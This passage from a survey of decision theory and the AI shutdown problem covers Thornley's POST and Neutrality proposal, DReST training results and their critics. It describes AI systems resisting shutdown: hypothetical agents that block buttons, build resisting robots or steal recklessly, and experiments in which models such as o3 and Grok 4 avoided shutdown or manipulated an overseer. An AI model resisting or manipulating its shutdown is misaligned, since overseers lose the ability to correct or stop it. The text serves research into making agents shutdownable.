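| Both | 2 | −0.5 | Between one and two oranges |

Accepting both offers leaves the consumer with as many apples on average as accepting neither, and half an orange more. The consumer still has an even chance of ending with (0, 0), but the other possible result is now (4, −1) instead of (4, −2). This improvement does not depend on the preference Lederman disputes, which is a preference for a coin flip between two trades that the consumer would not make separately. Negative Dominance permits the consumer to prefer accepting both offers because one possible result, (4, −1), is preferable to a possible result of accepting neither, (4, −2).

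If the two starting points are not equally likely, the members may need to randomise. Suppose the chance of starting with (4, −2) is a quarter. Accepting both offers would then raise the expected loss of oranges from 0.5 to 0.75, so the orange member would object. But it could agree to a lottery that removes the veto on the new trade with probability one third. The consumer would then end with (4, −1) a quarter of the time and with (0, 0) otherwise. Expected apples would stay at 1 and the expected loss of oranges would fall to 0.25.

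Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers B to A and has a gap between C and each of A and B. A suitable random agreement moves probability from A to B and leaves the probability of C unchanged. An agent with no such triple is effectively a utility maximiser, because its gaps behave like indifference. They conclude that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable, and that anyone who hopes to use incomplete preferences to make AI safe must find a way around the argument.

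Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch that others should make rigorous. It assumes that the members agree on how likely the various offers are and that negotiations don't break down. The members also look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade, which is odd if they are meant to be a single agent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the foresight could come, for example, from a designer or from the training process that shapes an AI system's preferences. AI systems might acquire complete preferences this way, but only if training rewards gains of this sort across many different trades.

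### Whether planning completes preferences

The fruit consumer can also get the benefit of the agreement without changing its preferences or settling how many oranges an apple is worth, if it compares whole plans before the coin flip. It prefers accepting both offers to accepting neither, which rules out accepting neither. The other three plans remain permissible, and the consumer has no preference among them.

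But each of the three remaining plans fits some exchange rate. Someone who watched the consumer accept both offers could not distinguish it from a consumer who values four apples at one and a half oranges. Some of Thornley's critics generalise this point. They say decision theory concerns behaviour, whatever goes on inside the agent, and an agent that remembers what it turned down behaves as if its preferences were complete. They also cite the Complete Class Theorem as a real coherence theorem. According to the theorem, a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete, which is the point in dispute.

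The critics are right that one course of undominated behaviour often looks like utility maximisation, but it doesn't always. If (0, 0), (4, −2) and (−2, 4) are all available, the consumer may keep (0, 0), and no single exchange rate between apples and oranges makes that the best choice. An agent that faces the same decision again may also choose differently. Thornley accepts that the policy makes behaviour more complete over time. But he thinks the agent acts as if its preferences were fully complete only once it has turned down, for every pair of options with a gap, something it prefers to one of the two. That could take a very long time or never happen. Critics answer that if offers arrive at random, an agent has to settle many of these choices in advance to avoid a dominated plan.

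*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a formal rule for planning with incomplete preferences, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans that its preferences permit and follows any of them that was not worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. The rule uses these earlier comparisons to break some ties, but it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

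Petersen assumes only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, which is weaker than transitivity. When there is no uncertainty, an agent that meets this condition is safe from forcing money pumps even if it never looks ahead. If it looks ahead and follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, it is also safe from non-forcing ones, because it reaches only outcomes that were permissible at the start. This also holds under uncertainty if the probabilities of events don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A version that uses backward induction doesn't need that restriction. These results don't conflict with Gustafsson's pump, because Petersen's agent uses past options to break ties.

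Some worry that repeated choices will gradually close the gaps in an agent's preferences, which Petersen calls "trammelling". Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows what choices might arise, because it could have chosen any of the plans that were permissible at the start. For example, a mule that can't rank hay against water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water.

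Suppose instead that the agent does not foresee a choice. It trades the egg and the dollar for the album, expecting no further offers, and the trader then offers the plain egg. The agent must refuse, although it has no preference between the egg and the album. Petersen proves that if unforeseen choices bring no new options, they do not restrict which of the originally permissible outcomes the agent may pick. If new options do appear, the agent may have to act as if it had some of the preferences it lacks. But if the options fall into classes, such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two in different classes, it can always choose freely among the best options of the different classes.

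Ordinary gaps rarely have this structure. The fruit consumer has no preference between (0, 0) and (4, −2) but prefers (5, 1) to both, so the options do not divide into separate classes. The result applies better to the agents that Thornley wants to build, because they compare trajectories of the same length and have no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

Wentworth objected that Dynamic Strong Maximality still does not give people the behaviour they need at shutdown. Suppose an agent has no preference between a plan in which someone presses its shutdown button and a plan in which nobody does. The rule lets it pick either. It might then make sure that the button is pressed, or prevent anyone from pressing it, and either way it would act from then on like an agent with complete preferences. For Wentworth, it does not matter that the other plan was once permissible. The agent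 should refuse to spend resources on influencing the button in either direction, while still spending them to get better results both if the button is pressed and if it is not.

Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans is not enough to keep an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. The plans are meant to leave the agent with no reason to move probability from one shutdown time to another, and Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to prevent interference. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both those conditions and Dynamic Strong Maximality.

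## Thornley's proposal for agents that allow shutdown

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that always did what people wanted would solve the problem, but training may not produce one, because developers may reward the wrong behaviour or the agent may learn the wrong goals even from the right rewards. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving agents a special kind of incomplete preferences as a safeguard, so that they would allow shutdown even if their goals were wrong.

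### Why indifference is not enough

In 2024 Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can raise or lower the chance that someone presses their shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates it with six assumptions. Three of them are that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it predicts its own later choices, and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under all six, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause someone to press it.

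So we can count on an agent to leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two results. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent, and a small change to either result can break that indifference. Suppose an agent that likes paperclips is indifferent between shutting down now and running for another day. If the extra day yielded one more paperclip, the agent would prefer to keep running, and if it yielded one fewer, the agent would prefer to shut down. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will rarely be indifferent. A preferential gap can survive such changes.

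### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

Thornley wants to train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the full course of an agent's states and actions until shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, if it likes paperclips, it prefers five paperclips to four when both trajectories last two steps, but it has no preference between one paperclip in a short trajectory and a million in a long one. In ordinary cases of incomplete preferences, a large enough improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it, but under POST no improvement creates a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

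Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Sweetening one option then shows whether the lack of preference is a gap or indifference. Under this definition, an agent that breaks every tie in favour of what it already has counts as having preferences, regardless of its internal states. The definition suits an engineering project because only the agent's behaviour matters for shutdown, and because it gives developers a specific behaviour to train, which is choosing at random between trajectories of different lengths.

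The agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length have little effect on whether it allows shutdown, as long as it does not value resistance for its own sake. The proposal's main attraction is that developers could rely on the agent to allow shutdown without first teaching it everything people care about.

### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley argues that a POST agent's random choice between lengths would not lead it to resist shutdown some of the time, because an agent competent enough to deploy never chooses between fixed lengths. It chooses between lotteries, and it gives every length some probability whatever it does. If it gave a length no probability, no later evidence could change its mind, and it might bet everything against that length for no gain. Resisting shutdown therefore only makes some lengths more likely and others less.

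Neutrality says, roughly, that the agent never accepts a worse outcome just to shift probability between lengths. More exactly, suppose two lotteries give positive probability to the same lengths. If the agent weakly prefers the first conditional on each of those lengths, and strictly prefers it conditional on at least one, then it always chooses the first.

To get from POST to Neutrality, we divide each lottery into parts, one for each trajectory length. Under POST, the agent has no preference between trajectories in different parts, so by Negative Dominance it has no preference between the parts. Thornley then adds a premise called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, which requires an agent with no preference among several options to prefer not to give something up to make some of them more likely. Neutrality follows, because an agent that gives something up to resist shutdown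 is making this kind of shift.

The premise is natural in simple cases. Someone with no preference among the ice creams on a prize wheel would not pay the seller a dollar to bias the spin. Thornley also expects ordinary training to teach agents to behave this way, because a robot's owner won't mind if it picks at random between two identical cups of coffee, but will mind if it bribes the barista to hand over the one on the right.

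But some agents with incomplete preferences violate the premise. The fruit consumer, for example, has no preference among (0, 0), (4, −2) and (−2, 4). Suppose a wheel gives (0, 0) with probability 0.8 and each of the two trades with probability 0.1. The consumer can change these probabilities to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 by agreeing to give up an apple if the wheel lands on (0, 0). The expected gain rises from 0.2 of each fruit to 0.6 apples and 0.8 oranges, so the consumer prefers to accept this deal. This preference depends on the kind of preference that Lederman finds inexplicable, so anyone who shares Lederman's view has a reason to favour Thornley's premise over the multi-utility theory.

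### The paperclip case

Thornley illustrates Neutrality with an agent that cares only about paperclips and can either allow or resist shutdown. If the agent resists, it loses one paperclip but makes a long trajectory much more likely.

| Choice | Paperclips if the trajectory is short | Paperclips if it is long | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
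| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. An agent that satisfies Neutrality compares the options separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip than resisting, whether the trajectory is short or long, so the agent always allows it, which is the behaviour Wentworth asked for.

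The argument works only when resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off in this sense. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resistance takes time and energy that the agent could use to pursue its goals. One exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent blocks the button by accident, so several independent buttons should solve the problem.

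A harder exception arises if the agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its power. It might then expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and keeps running. Resist is then better if the trajectory is long and worse if it is short, so Neutrality doesn't determine which option the agent chooses. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer to put very little effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail. This reply relies on the agent drawing that inference.

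### Why the 2004 theorem does not describe neutral agents

A POST agent can have a multi-utility representation in which the functions differ in how much value they give to a longer trajectory. Suppose each function counts paperclips and adds a constant c to every long trajectory, and the set contains one such function for every real number c. For any short trajectory and any long one, some functions give higher utility to the short one and others to the long one. All the functions rank trajectories of the same length in the same way, so the agent satisfies POST.

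In the paperclip case, Allow is worth 1.2 + 0.1c and Resist is worth 1.8 + 0.9c, so Allow is at least as good only if c is −0.75 or less. The functions rank the two differently, so the agent has a gap between them, and if it chooses at random in such cases, it will sometimes resist. Because c can be any number, all the functions can give the same ranking only if both lotteries give a long trajectory exactly the same probability. So whenever resisting changes that probability, the agent has no preference between allowing and resisting, however much it loses by resisting.

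Neutral agents avoid this result by violating the theorem's axioms. Thornley gives an example for Independence, with three lotteries:

- X gives 1 paperclip in a short trajectory with probability 0.8, and 6 in a long one with probability 0.2.
- Y gives 1 paperclip in a short trajectory with probability 0.2, and 5 in a long one with probability 0.8.
- Z gives 1 paperclip in a long trajectory for certain.

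A neutral agent prefers X to Y, since X is as good if the trajectory is short and better if it is long. When each is mixed evenly with Z, the mixture with X gives 1.83 paperclips on average if the trajectory is long, and the mixture with Y gives 2.78. The short trajectories are still equally good, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y, which violates Independence. Mixing in Z lowers X's average for long trajectories more because X rarely leads to one.

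Continuity fails too. Thornley's paper does not make this point, but it takes only a few lines to check. Let s and s′ be short trajectories such that the agent prefers s to s′, and let l be a long trajectory. For each whole number n above 1, compare these two lotteries:

(1 − 1/n)s + (1/n)l and (1/n)s′ + (1 − 1/n)l.

Both lotteries give some probability to each length. The first is better if the trajectory is short, and they are equally good if it is long, so a neutral agent prefers the first for every n. As n grows, the first lottery converges to s and the second to l, so Continuity would require the agent to weakly prefer s to l. If this preference is strict, it violates POST. If the agent is indifferent between s and l, then by Transitivity it prefers l to s′, which also violates POST. Therefore, a transitive agent that satisfies POST and Neutrality and has at least one preference between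 short trajectories cannot satisfy Continuity. Under Neutrality, the probability of each length doesn't matter as long as it is above zero, so the agent's preferences can change abruptly when one of these probabilities reaches zero.

### Complete preferences in deployment

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. There is a 1% chance that it will be shut down in between. Taking the $1 is better if the shutdown happens, so Neutrality does not require the agent to wait for the $3.

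Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The derivation assumes that the agent satisfies the four classical axioms when it compares lotteries over trajectories of a single length. It also uses Transitivity, a weak form of Independence, and a common scale for utilities at different lengths. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ calculates a lottery's expected utility conditional on each length and adds the results, ignoring how likely each length is. With dollars as utilities, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. By adjusting the scales, developers can make the agent act as if the lengths had any fixed probabilities they choose. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment.

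Neutrality+ makes the agent's preferences complete over all lotteries that give positive probability to the same lengths. If Thornley is right about competent agents, these are the only lotteries it will face in deployment. The gaps in its preferences matter in training, when it chooses between fixed lengths. The proposal therefore need not fail if critics are right that capable agents will act on complete preferences. The agent still would not maximise expected utility, because it violates Independence.

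### Training and tests

Standard reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, tends to teach an agent to repeat the best action and so does not reliably produce random choice. Thornley's method gives less reward for repeating a trajectory length and hides the agent's earlier choices from it, so that it cannot simply alternate. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe the reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same game many times, and in round i a coin of value c earns a reward of

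λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most coins it could collect at the current length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, the factor in front of c/m is 0.9 for another long trajectory and about 1.11 for a short one. Dividing by m removes the advantage long trajectories would get from containing more coins. The best policy for this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as many coins as possible at each length.

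In 2025 Thornley and colleagues found that the method worked for simple agents in a single gridworld, a small grid where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. With the two training algorithms they tried, DReST agents were 11% and 18% more useful in the new gridworlds than agents with ordinary rewards. A useful agent here is one that collects a large share of the coins available at the trajectory length it chose, so the measure doesn't count coins it loses by choosing a short trajectory. The ordinary agents had done better on the training gridworlds, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice reduces overfitting.

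Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model on written versions of these choices. They then gave it a chance to avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer. The model did so 91% of the time without DReST and 47% of the time with it. Answering at random would give 50%, so the lower figure might only mean that the model had learned to do that.

A later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a better test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one test question, a model is drafting a mayor's speech. It can leave the chance of a late shutdown at 40%, or raise it to 70% and lose one point of quality regardless of when shutdown comes. The 70% option increases the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so the question has the same structure as the paperclip case. Over 500 such questions, Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62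 to 0.30 after training, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Random answering would have moved both averages towards 0.5, so it doesn't explain these results. The training questions had involved only fixed lengths, so this is some evidence that teaching POST also encourages Neutrality.

The evidence is clearer for Qwen, which still favoured influencing shutdown in control questions where this improved its score at every length, as Neutrality requires. Llama became reluctant even then, so it may have learned to leave shutdown alone in general. Both models still gave some probability to influencing shutdown when this lowered their scores, whereas Neutrality requires a probability of zero. The questions also stated every probability and score and listed the options, so the results don't show what a more capable agent with bad goals would do if it had to discover for itself how to resist shutdown.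 *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, which could help to test agents in more realistic work.

### Recklessness and precommitment

Because neutral agents ignore the chance of early shutdown, they can be reckless. In an example from Thornley, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down early. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so the expected totals are $100 for working and $3 for stealing. But stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so a neutral agent steals.

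Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft, because it will not resist. Developers would have to get POST right on the first attempt, but could correct everything else later. This is a good answer if the agent steals a dollar, but it is less reassuring if the agent's reckless act does damage that retraining cannot undo.

Neutral agents may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent has earned $2 and is about to receive news. If the news is bad, it will earn nothing more in a long trajectory. If the news is good, it could earn another $3, but will probably shut down first. Before the news arrives, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. The robot raises the agent's average total in long trajectories from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves its total in short ones at $2, so a neutral agent builds the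 robot if doing so is free. After hearing the news, the agent would not resist at a cost. Its preferences change when the news arrives, which violates Independence in the same way as before.

If the robot costs $1, the agent earns less at either length by building it, so Neutrality rules it out. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly in practice, and agents that make them to choose the cheapest method, which would usually be easy to notice. He also concedes that money pumps against violations of Independence could give agents a reason to change their preferences. The usual reply is that these arguments assume Completeness, but it helps less here because Neutrality+ makes preferences complete over the lotteries met in deployment. Thornley relies instead on preference changes being difficult, costly and easy to detect.

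### Whether the safeguard is worth its cost

Thorstad doubts that the 2024 theorem shows a need for agents of the kind Thornley proposes. The theorem concerns an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes would also be reluctant to ignore it. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that lack such concern, but Thorstad argues that an agent can be imperfectly aligned and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

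The experiments that Thorstad reviews do not settle this. When Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told models that continuing a series of maths problems would trigger shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the models were instructed to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply. Thorstad takes these results as weak evidence of danger, since the task was harmless and most of the 13 models did not persist. For the same reasons, the results are also weak evidence that models would be safe when the stakes are high.

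Thorstad also objects that POST makes agents less useful. If pressing a button would let an agent run longer and collect more coins, a DReST agent still presses it only half the time, however many coins are at stake. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that not paying is better whether or not jail follows, and so ignores how paying affects the chance of jail.

Thornley had answered a similar charge. The tax dodger goes wrong because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a long trajectory over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Its owner may still lose out, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss. The owner can avoid some of it by keeping the agent running. A neutral agent can also give up something to avoid traffic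 and other accidents, because only a shutdown signal ends a trajectory. But it will not give up anything to avoid behaviour that makes people want to shut it down, so the loss from reckless behaviour remains.

### A rival that keeps preferences complete

Benavoli and colleagues model shutdown as part of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning what they are. The person's preferences may be incomplete, but in the shutdown part of the model a single utility function represents them. Each action includes a choice to shut down or keep running, and following the person's instruction earns a bonus. Any finite bonus could be too small if disobeying let the machine finish enough extra tasks. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank options first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and use task success only to break ties. These preferences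 are non-Archimedean, because no amount of task success can outweigh a failure to follow the instruction. They are complete but violate Continuity. The machine complies because it puts the instruction first, so developers must make that priority reliable, whereas Thornley's agent needs no concern for instructions. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build their ranking into a real system.
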